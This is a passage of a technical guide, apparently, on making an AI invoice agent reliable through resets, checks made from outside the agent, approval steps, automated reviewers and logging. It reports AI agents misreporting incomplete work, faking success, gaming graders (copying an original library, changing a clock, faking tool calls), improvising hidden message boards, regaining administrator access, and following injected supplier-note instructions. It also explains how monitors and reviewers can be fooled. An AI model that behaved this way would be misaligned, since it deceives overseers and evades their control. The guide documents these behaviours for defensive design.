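Engineers have long restarted programs on a schedule, before anything goes wrong, a practice called software rejuvenation. It works on programs that deteriorate as they run, for example by using up memory. It is less certain that agents deteriorate as they run. Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Hamilton's analysis of METR's tests, by contrast, found that the chance of failure usually falls as a task goes on. If Hamilton's pattern holds for office work, restarts limit the damage from failures but don't prevent many.

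A standard formula for saving a program's progress gives a rough interval. Let C be the cost of each restart in minutes, M the average time between failures and T the time between restarts. Restarts use up C/T of the working time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so failures use up about T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two are equal:

T ≈ √(2CM)

If a restart takes 3 minutes and the agent fails every 600 minutes on average, T is √3,600, or 60 minutes. Restarts and failures then each use up 5% of the working time. The exact interval matters little, since restarting every 30 minutes or every two hours raises the total loss only from 10% to 12.5%. Restarting every four hours would raise it to about 21%. Faster restarts should be more frequent, so if one took three seconds, the formula would give an interval of about eight minutes.

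The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure at once, so the last saved state is good. Suppose the agent picks up a false supplier note at 9:10 and the company saves its state every hour. The 10:00 copy and every later one contain the note. If a clerk discovers it at 15:30, restoring the 15:00 copy brings it back. The company has to return to a state from before 9:10, which is why it needs an approved baseline as well as recent copies.

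Unnoticed faults also distort M, which reflects only recorded failures. An agent that pays the wrong amounts without anyone noticing therefore looks very reliable, and the formula gives fewer resets. The damage in this case is lost money, which the company can't recover by repeating half an hour of work.

For hidden faults, it is more useful to ask how many invoices each could affect. With hourly resets, a mistaken assumption in the context could spoil about 25 invoices, worth some €5,000. If the company clears the context after every invoice, the same assumption could spoil only one.

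### The message board that came back

A reset can work technically without stopping the behaviour that prompted it. OpenAI rebuilt the internal package service after its test agents took it over, and the new copy was running on 6 July 2026. Two days later, OpenAI reports, agents set up a new message board there, using a different feature to leave their notes.

The rebuild had removed the old board, but the tests still included impossible tasks, and many agents could still write to the same service. The models were also the same, and restarting a model doesn't remove the habits it learned in training. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

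On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. After a serious compromise, a company therefore has to replace both the credentials and the keys that can create new ones, and clean any shared storage that its agents can read.

The invoice company therefore has to change its setup as well as restart the agent when a fault recurs. If the agent splits a payment to get under its limit, a fresh session will be just as likely to split the next one, so the harness has to block payment splitting.

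### A schedule for the invoice agent

| When | What the company resets |
|---|---|
| After each invoice | The working context and the microVM |
| After each four-hour run | The harness, from its known image, and all credentials |
| Every month | The image, with security updates, and any approved notes that are out of date |
| After a suspected attack | Everything above, plus keys and shared storage, once somebody has saved a copy |

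Clearing the context after each invoice uses relatively few extra tokens. If the fixed instructions take up 3,000 tokens, loading them 200 times a day adds 600,000 tokens, slightly more than the limit for one difficult invoice. Clearing the context also keeps the instructions near the start of a short context.

The agent should begin with no stored memory of its own. People already maintain bank details and order numbers in the company's records. If the agent keeps misreading one supplier's layout, a clerk can add a note to the approved baseline, with its source and an expiry date.

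The main drawback is that an agent that starts afresh with every invoice can't notice patterns across invoices. It won't notice that the same stationer has sent five in one morning, because it has no memory of the first four. The harness's log still contains all five, so the company can look for such patterns there.

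## Checking the agent's work from outside

The harness's log shows which payments the agent requested, but not whether the company owed the money. The agent's report isn't independent evidence of that, because it comes from the model that did the matching. An outside check tests the result without letting the agent alter the test or supply the answer, for example by comparing the invoice with the warehouse's record of what arrived.

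### How often agents misreport their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to explain what their reviews had covered. Each set of files was short enough to read in full, but the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Across models, that rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

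The false claims often hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that someone had to look again.

The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the percentages probably don't apply to an agent reading a one-page invoice. But more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Having agents use helpers got more files read, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

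Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the databases they were supposed to change. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in just under half of their failures, or about one in ten of all conversations. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed no refund. In a telephone-company simulation, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in 3% of failures. Agents may misreport less when somebody else can check, but Advani tested only one such setting, with 15 false claims, so other differences could explain the gap.

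Work can also pass an automated test and still be poor. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. They rejected some changes for style, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to comments, so current agents probably do better.

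### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input covered | Computing, and expert time to state the property | Anything the statement leaves out |
| Reading back the real system | The change took place | One extra query | Whether the change was right |
| Reconciliation with independent records | The result agrees with what somebody else recorded | Keeping those records | Errors that both records share |
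| Tests the agent can't edit | The result is right in the cases tested | Hours to write, little to run | Cases nobody thought of |
| Review by a person | Somebody who knows the work finds it acceptable | Minutes for each item | Errors that a tired or hurried reader overlooks |
| Review by another model | The result looks plausible | Seconds and a small fee | Confident false claims |

The table lists the checks from the firmest guarantee to the weakest. The weaker checks tend to cover a wider range of problems, since a person may notice one that nobody wrote into a rule. A company therefore usually needs a combination.

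Reading back the result of an action takes less effort than any other useful check. After the harness sends a payment, for example, it can check the bank's records to see what happened. In the airline simulation, reading back would have exposed an agent that reported a refund nobody had issued. But it would not catch a payment to a fraudster, which appears in the bank's records just as a genuine one does.

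Reconciliation can catch some wrong payments that reading back would confirm, such as the one to the stationer who delivered only half the paper. But the warehouse's count has to be independent. If a worker copies the quantity from the invoice, the two records will match whatever is in the boxes.

Human review takes a lot of effort and is less consistent than one might expect. METR's reviewers approved only 68% of the human-written changes they were given, though the projects had already accepted all of them. Reviewers also want easier checks to come first. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 66.5% of respondents required AI-written changes to pass automated tests before they would put effort into a review, and 41.8% required evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The invoice company should likewise let software reject invoices whose sums don't add up,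 and leave the clerk the questions that need judgement.

A second model is cheap enough to review everything, but Advani found that models were poor at spotting false claims of success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five models tested scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations. They tended to accept claims from agents that sounded confident, and giving them the full task requirements didn't help. A simple program that looked at word patterns caught 72% of the false claims when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, while the best model caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it worked less well on a kind of business it hadn't been trained on.

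The five reviewing models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The five also saw only a record of the agent's run and had no access to the database. Smyth and colleagues also used a model to classify agents' reports, but gave it a measured list of the files each agent had opened. A company that wants a model to review invoices should give it the bank's and the warehouse's records, so that it does not have to rely on the agent's account alone.

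A reviewing model can also suggest where to look. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break a program's unstated rules, usually without crashing it or setting off automated tools. Anthropic tested four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. Even an unreliable reviewer's suspicions are useful if somebody can confirm them.

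### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent can pass a check in a way the check's designer never considered. OpenAI gave several examples in its August 2026 account of how its models had behaved in training and testing. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and the grader compared what the two programs did. The agent obtained the original through a flaw in the set-up and submitted a copy, which passed. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set one, so it took control of the machine and changed its clock. In both cases the grader rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely later in training.

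Besides misusing compaction to hide cheating, some models tried to interfere with the automated grading program or printed output meant to mislead it. The monitors' logs stayed intact, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. A checker who relied on the agent's own text could mistake a faked call for a real one.

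In ordinary office work, an agent can pass a check in much simpler ways. Suppose the company accepts any invoice once the agent has attached a valid order number. An agent that can't find the right order could attach the number of another open order from the same supplier. The invoice would pass the check, and the company might pay for something it never bought.

Better training may reduce the problem, but progress so far is limited. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards a convincing report more reliably than completed work, though they didn't test this. OpenAI had earlier trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

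### Keeping checks out of the agent's reach

These failures suggest six rules:

1. Run the check outside the sandbox, with a credential that the agent doesn't hold. An agent that controls the checking program can choose its own result.
2. Get each fact from the system responsible for it. The bank knows whether a payment went out, and the harness's log shows which tools the agent really used.
3. Don't let the agent change any record that the check relies on. If it could edit delivery records, it could make a missing delivery appear.
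4. Keep the expected answers where the agent can't read them.
5. Check the route as well as the result. The copied library would have passed any comparison of outputs, but a log of the files the agent opened could have revealed the copying.
6. Count the items checked, and treat a missing result as a failure.

The last rule is easy to neglect. According to Raftari, Anthropic reviewed its past hacking tests after three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026. It found the fourth only when it examined sessions that the first review had left out. Similarly, if 200 invoices arrived and a check finds no errors in 180 of them, the other 20 may still contain errors.

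Hiding the answers makes it harder for an agent to correct failed work, because it can't see why the work failed. A company can give the agent one set of tests to practise on and keep another for the final check. It can also give a general reason, such as "the amount doesn't agree with our records", without revealing the amount.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proof checkers can check proofs about software as well as mathematics. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. A model may produce nonsense while searching for a proof, but the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

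In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied this method to open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

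According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 starting points from which OSS-Fuzz tests the libraries. From each one, the program will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a condition its programmers wrote into the code. Ordinary testing can try only some of those inputs. But the proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they don't cover uses of a library that the starting points never reach.

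They also don't show that the libraries give correct answers. A program that calculates sales tax could round every amount the wrong way and never crash. To rule that out, somebody has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and the specification can be wrong too. Suppose the invoice company proves that its harness never sends a payment larger than the value of the order. Even if the proof is flawless, the harness could pay a €900 order twice, because each payment is within the limit. The company should have specified that the total payments against an order never exceed its value.

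Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Google DeepMind's figures are consistent with their argument. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. This reduces what somebody has to read 250-fold, but those 26,000 lines can still contain a mistake.

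For the invoice company, a proof about the harness would be useful mainly for a few short rules, such as the limit on payments against an order. No proof can show that a supplier delivered the paper.

### Splitting a long job into checked stages

Outside checks can also make long jobs more reliable, because the agent can repeat a stage that fails. Suppose the company asks its agent to reconcile a year of supplier accounts, which would take a skilled person eight hours, and the agent gets the whole job right half the time. If the chance of failure is constant throughout, each one-hour stage succeeds with probability

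p = 0.5^(1/8) ≈ 0.917

Now suppose the company checks every stage and allows one retry. If the check catches a fraction c of failures, the chance of getting a stage right is

p + (1 − p) × c × p

A stage comes out right if the agent succeeds on the first try, or if it fails, the check catches the failure, and the retry succeeds. The chance that all eight stages are right is the probability of getting one stage right, raised to the eighth power. The agent stops if the check rejects a stage twice.

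| Arrangement | Finished and right | Finished but wrong | Stopped by a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Check catches 80% of failures | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Check catches every failure | 95% | 0% | 5% |

With the perfect check, retries add about 40 minutes on average to the eight hours of work. The remaining failures are also less harmful, because the agent stops and somebody knows the job needs attention. With the weaker check, most remaining failures look like finished work.

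The calculation makes several favourable assumptions, including that a retry is independent of the first attempt, so an agent that has just failed a stage is no more likely than before to fail it again. METR's earlier finding that an agent failed some tasks every time makes this doubtful. If half of all retries failed, even a perfect check would give only 71% success. A retry is more likely to help if something changes, such as the model, the instructions or the information available.

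The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects good work. If it wrongly rejected one good stage in ten, success would fall to 78%, although a person could rescue many of the jobs that stopped. METR found that automated tests rejected valid work on one of 27 coding problems. OpenAI pointed out that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, which can make the tests too strict for other valid solutions.

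These figures also depend on a constant failure rate. If failures are more common near the start of a task, as Hamilton's analysis suggests, a one-hour stage succeeds only about 82% of the time, and the overall success rate with perfect checks drops to about 77%. Checking each stage separately can also miss errors that span stages. The agent could count the same invoice in both March and April, and each month could still pass its own check, so the company also needs to check the whole year.

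### Previews, staging and rollback

Actions that are hard to undo should be checked before they run. A preview shows what an action would change without carrying it out. For a payment, the harness could list the supplier, the account, the amount and what remains of the order. Staging makes the change on a copy or in a holding area, and rollback restores the previous state.

| Action | Can the company undo it? |
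|---|---|
| Drafting a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Changing a supplier's record | Yes, if the system keeps the old value |
| Deleting files | Only while a separate copy exists |
| Completing a bank transfer | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Accepting a contract | Only if its terms or the other party allow it |
| Sending an email or leaking data | No |

A preview can go out of date. If a manager cancels an order after the harness has prepared the preview, the payment may no longer be right, so the harness should recompute the change just before acting and stop if it differs from the preview. Staging protects the live system only when the agent cannot reach the live system. The PocketOS agent, for example, got from a test copy to the live database.

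Rollback can destroy good work along with bad. If a company discovers at 16:00 that its agent has been misfiling invoices since noon, restoring the noon copy of the database also removes everything clerks entered that afternoon. It is better to record the old value with each change the agent makes, so that someone can reverse only the agent's changes. Even that fails if people have already acted on the wrong records.

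A delay can keep an action reversible for longer, as Railway's 48-hour wait does for deletions. The invoice harness could hold each payment for an hour before sending it, so that other software can compare the payment with independent records while a clerk can still cancel it. An extra hour matters little for most invoices. The agent would have to take its last invoice an hour before the run's permission expires, which leaves three hours for about 100 invoices.

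### Checks for the invoice agent

The company can now build its checks around the life of an invoice:

1. Before accepting a payment request, the harness confirms that a person created the order, that the lines on the invoice add up, and that all payments against the order stay within its value.
2. During the one-hour hold, a separate program compares the invoice with the warehouse's delivery record. If they disagree, the payment waits for a clerk. For services such as a roof repair, the person who ordered the work confirms that it is finished.
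3. After the harness sends the payment, the same program reads the bank's record, using a credential that can't move money. It compares the reference, amount and account, and reports any payment that appears on only one side.
4. Every evening, the program counts the invoices that arrived and checks that each one is paid, blocked or waiting. This catches any that the agent skipped.
5. Every month, a clerk compares the accounts with statements from the suppliers, who will usually notice if the company hasn't paid them.

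A clerk should also process ten randomly chosen invoices a day without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the results with the agent's. At three minutes each, this takes half an hour. Some of the ten should be invoices that the agent reported as blocked, because an agent that gives up on difficult invoices makes few wrong payments but leaves the work undone.

These checks would stop the payment for the missing paper if the warehouse had counted the delivery. They would not catch a manager who orders something the company doesn't need, or a warehouse worker who signs for goods that never came. The most common problem will probably be late paperwork. If the warehouse takes a day to record one delivery in ten, about 20 correct invoices will be waiting each evening, and clerks may start approving them without checking. The company should make sure the warehouse records deliveries promptly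 before relying on this check.

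## Asking for approval before risky actions

An approval step pauses an agent before a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. This can prevent harm that could not be undone later, but only if the person is able to judge the action and does so before answering. People who approve actions one at a time may stop checking them and approve them anyway.

### Which actions should wait

An action is a candidate for approval if it cannot be undone, costs a lot, reaches someone outside the company, or falls outside the agent's scope. Every payment is hard to undo and goes to an outsider, so applying these criteria strictly would send all 200 daily invoices to a clerk. The one-hour hold lets ordinary payments within the scope record go ahead without approval. A clerk should decide on exceptions, such as an invoice above the €2,000 limit.

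The agent should be blocked from requesting some actions, such as changes to a supplier's bank details. If a clerk can approve such a change with one click, a fraud can succeed through a single careless approval. A person should make the change in the supplier register, after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

Software developers draw similar lines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Most were comfortable granting limited, low-risk access but more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. The researchers also recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a clerk who refuses one half of a split payment should be able to rule out splitting altogether.

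### What the approver needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

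An approval request can describe the next step accurately and still mislead the person approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so the problem shows only in the file's history.

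The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
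| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Real approvers would probably do worse, because harmful requests are much rarer at work and people have less reason to expect one.

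For a roofer's invoice of €2,350, the clerk's screen should show:

- the supplier's registered account and when it last changed
- the invoice amount beside the order's value and any earlier payments
- the rule that stopped the payment
- how long the clerk will have to cancel after saying yes.

When the harness asks someone to approve a payment, it should take the supplier, account, amount and invoice from the company's records, because agents often misreport their own work. The approval should cover only those details. If any of them changes, the harness has to ask again, and a request that nobody answers should expire.

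### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with roughly 93% in the company's earlier figures. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't prove this. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of them.

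People push back in other ways. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users in real coding sessions interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their prompts. The experienced Claude Code users who approve more actions automatically also interrupt the agent more often.

A better test is to plant a bad request and count how many people catch it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

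Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. The reviewer blocked 89.0% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed only 6 that a tester had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. An engineer guarding a live database would probably check more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes didn't change during a session.

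Evidence from real projects suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates that year, so better code may explain some of the rise in approval.

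Fewer approval requests should help whichever explanation is right. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and automated reviewers can remove most of the rest.

### How an automated reviewer works

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe how it handles a proposed action:

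1. Claude Code applies the user's fixed rules. Some block an action outright, and others require a person's answer.
2. It allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, which reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls.
4. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again and reasons before deciding.
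5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The last step requires a user to be present. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working. The invoice harness should instead stop working on that invoice and leave it for a clerk.

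The reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive agent could talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, since those may contain hostile text. As a result, it may not know what an action affects. For example, if the agent asks to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't look up whose job that is.

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly those that cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again.

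*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. An automated reviewer examined the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted someone. It refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

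### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic first tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In newer tests, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers and 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12% before improvements. The tests used different material, so the figures don't form a trend. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

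An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, produced much worse results. It used deliberately vague requests, such as one to delete old test files without saying whose. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. For 132 of the 143 such actions, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that the action broke. A human approver with the same information could easily have made the same mistake.

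The researchers then added a sentence or two stating the permitted scope. The reviewers now approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help when the scope was missing. The invoice company should therefore give both the agent and the reviewer its scope record.

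A reviewer may still override a rule it has understood. In one run where the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them. Most of its reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A firm limit, such as the ban on new suppliers, should be enforced in the harness, so that the reviewer can't weigh it against other considerations.

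### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the invoice agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day, or 25 per invoice, and five of them are harmful. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's first test. On an average day:

- it stops 5 × 0.83, or about 4 harmful calls
- it misses about 1
- it blocks 4,995 × 0.004, or about 20 harmless calls.

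Of about 24 blocks, only 4 are right, or roughly one in six. The reviewer is accurate on each call, but harmless calls are so numerous that even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The proportion depends heavily on how common harmful calls are:

| Harmful calls a day | Stopped | Missed | False alarms | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 20 | 68% |
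| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 | 2% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the alarms is false, and a person who reviews them all will learn to dismiss them. It is therefore better to send most blocked actions back to the agent before involving a person, so that a false alarm usually requires only another attempt.

The reviewer's second look matters too, because the quick first pass raises many false alarms. In Anthropic's test, the first pass alone missed only 6.6% of harmful actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, the invoice agent would face about 425 false alarms a day.

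The company can also send fewer calls for review. If all five harmful calls were among the 200 that request a payment, reviewing only those 200 would produce fewer than one false alarm a day, and about five in six blocked calls would be harmful. This assumes that error rates are the same for payments as for other calls, which may be optimistic. These rates also come from coding agents, so the company would need to measure its own before relying on them for invoices.

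Missing even one call a day adds up to more than 200 in a working year, so the reviewer can't replace the payment limits or the one-hour hold.

### A check, a formality or someone to blame

People disagree about what human approval achieves. Those who consider it a real check can cite evidence that users reject 39% of plans and Hossain and colleagues' finding that better information reduced harmful approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with its testers' poor results if the reviewer is an expert who sees a few important requests rather than hundreds of routine ones.

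Others regard approval as largely a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve everything automatically, the agent has more autonomy in practice than in the company's policy, and the company should assess it accordingly. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people refuse, and testing approvers with deliberately wrong proposals, which software blocks before they can take effect. Asking approvers whether they are careful isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 people supervising a coding agent were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

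A more cynical view is that approval mainly gives a company someone to blame. If a clerk gets 200 requests a day and approves a fraudulent one, the log shows the clerk's name, even though the company designed a job nobody could do attentively. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found supervision more demanding were also more likely to say they had approved code they didn't fully understand.

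Approval is a real check if the clerk catches most planted errors and can refuse requests without falling behind. Otherwise, the manager who chose the number of requests should share responsibility for any errors that get through.

### Matching requests to what people can judge

Office workers who can't judge a command need approval requests in plain language, but plain language alone isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry spend about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

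People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Those who reviewed only the actions a model sent them blocked 54%, though the model sent them all seven overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, which stopped only 40%.

The third group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about. A rule to ask only postpones the decision to a moment when the action looks helpful. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, as nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but a clerk spending the company's money has less freedom to do so. Participants were also judging a simulation, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

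The invoice company should decide as much as it can in advance and ask clerks only about things they understand. A clerk can tell whether the roof repair was worth €2,350, but probably can't tell whether a script is safe.

| Proposed action | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Reading an invoice, order or supplier record | The harness allows it |
| Running a script on an attachment | The harness allows it inside the sandbox |
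| Paying a registered supplier within the limits | The harness, followed by the one-hour hold |
| Emailing a supplier about a missing order number, if the company adds this to the agent's job | An automated reviewer, with blocked emails going to a clerk |
| Paying more than €2,000 | A clerk who knows the order |
| Adding a supplier or changing bank details | The harness refuses, and a person handles it separately |

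The automated reviewer has a small role here because the agent has so few permitted actions that fixed rules can cover most of them. A coding agent needs a reviewer much more because it can run almost any command. If ten exceptions a day reach the clerk and each takes two minutes, the clerk will spend 20 minutes a day on approvals. Approving all 200 payments at the same pace would take nearly seven hours.

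## Monitoring and stopping a running agent

The invoice company lets most payments go ahead without anyone's approval, so it must notice quickly when a run is going wrong and be able to stop it. Monitoring means examining a record of the agent's actions while it works. This limits damage only if a person or program acts on an alarm in time. Twice in 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm early enough to limit the damage, but the agents carried on.

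### What to record

| Record | Example for the invoice agent | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | A payment request and the harness's answer | A second payment for the same invoice |
| Destinations | Every address the harness or a script tries to contact | A script looking for a way online |
| Permission changes | New credentials, new accounts, edits to the scope record | Access that no person granted |
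| Data moved | How many supplier records the agent reads for one invoice | An agent that copies the whole supplier register |
| Reasoning, where the provider supplies it | The text the model writes before it chooses a call | A plan to get around a refusal |

Tool results take up a lot of space, but a log without them can be useless after an attack. Anthropic points out that if hostile text in a result, such as an email, leads an agent to send out data, such a log shows only a successful, authorised request. If the log also includes the email, an investigator can find the instruction that caused the request. Anthropic also prefers to inspect results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

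The log has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Otherwise, the agent or an attacker who had taken control of it could remove the evidence of a mistake. In the July incident, the models' attempts to tamper with their records didn't reach the logs that OpenAI's monitors used. The invoice company's harness should write its log to storage that allows new entries but not edits or deletions. A separate account should control that storage, because the company wrote the harness itself and an attacker may find a flaw in it.

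The log will contain bank details, so few people should have access to it. It will also contain any hostile emails the agent received, and a model that reads the log could follow the instructions in them. The company should give that model no tools except a way to raise an alarm.

A gap in the log should also trigger an alarm. If the log storage fails at 10:00 and the agent carries on until noon, the company has no record of two hours of payments. The harness should therefore log each call before passing it on, and stop passing calls on when it can't write to the log.

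### Why isolation hides the agent from security software

The virtual machine that contains an agent such as Claude Cowork also prevents a company's own security software from monitoring what happens inside it. The software can detect only that one large program is running. Logs retrieved afterwards help an investigation, but they come too late to interrupt the agent.

A company can recover much of this visibility by recording what crosses the boundary. The invoice agent's microVM has no network and returns only three short values, so the harness can record nearly everything that matters. The harness should also save each script and its error messages before deleting the microVM, or they will be lost.

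A coding agent that works inside a virtual machine for hours is harder to follow from outside, so its owner may also need monitoring software inside the machine. The owner should trust that software's records less than those kept outside, because the agent might be able to interfere with them.

### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

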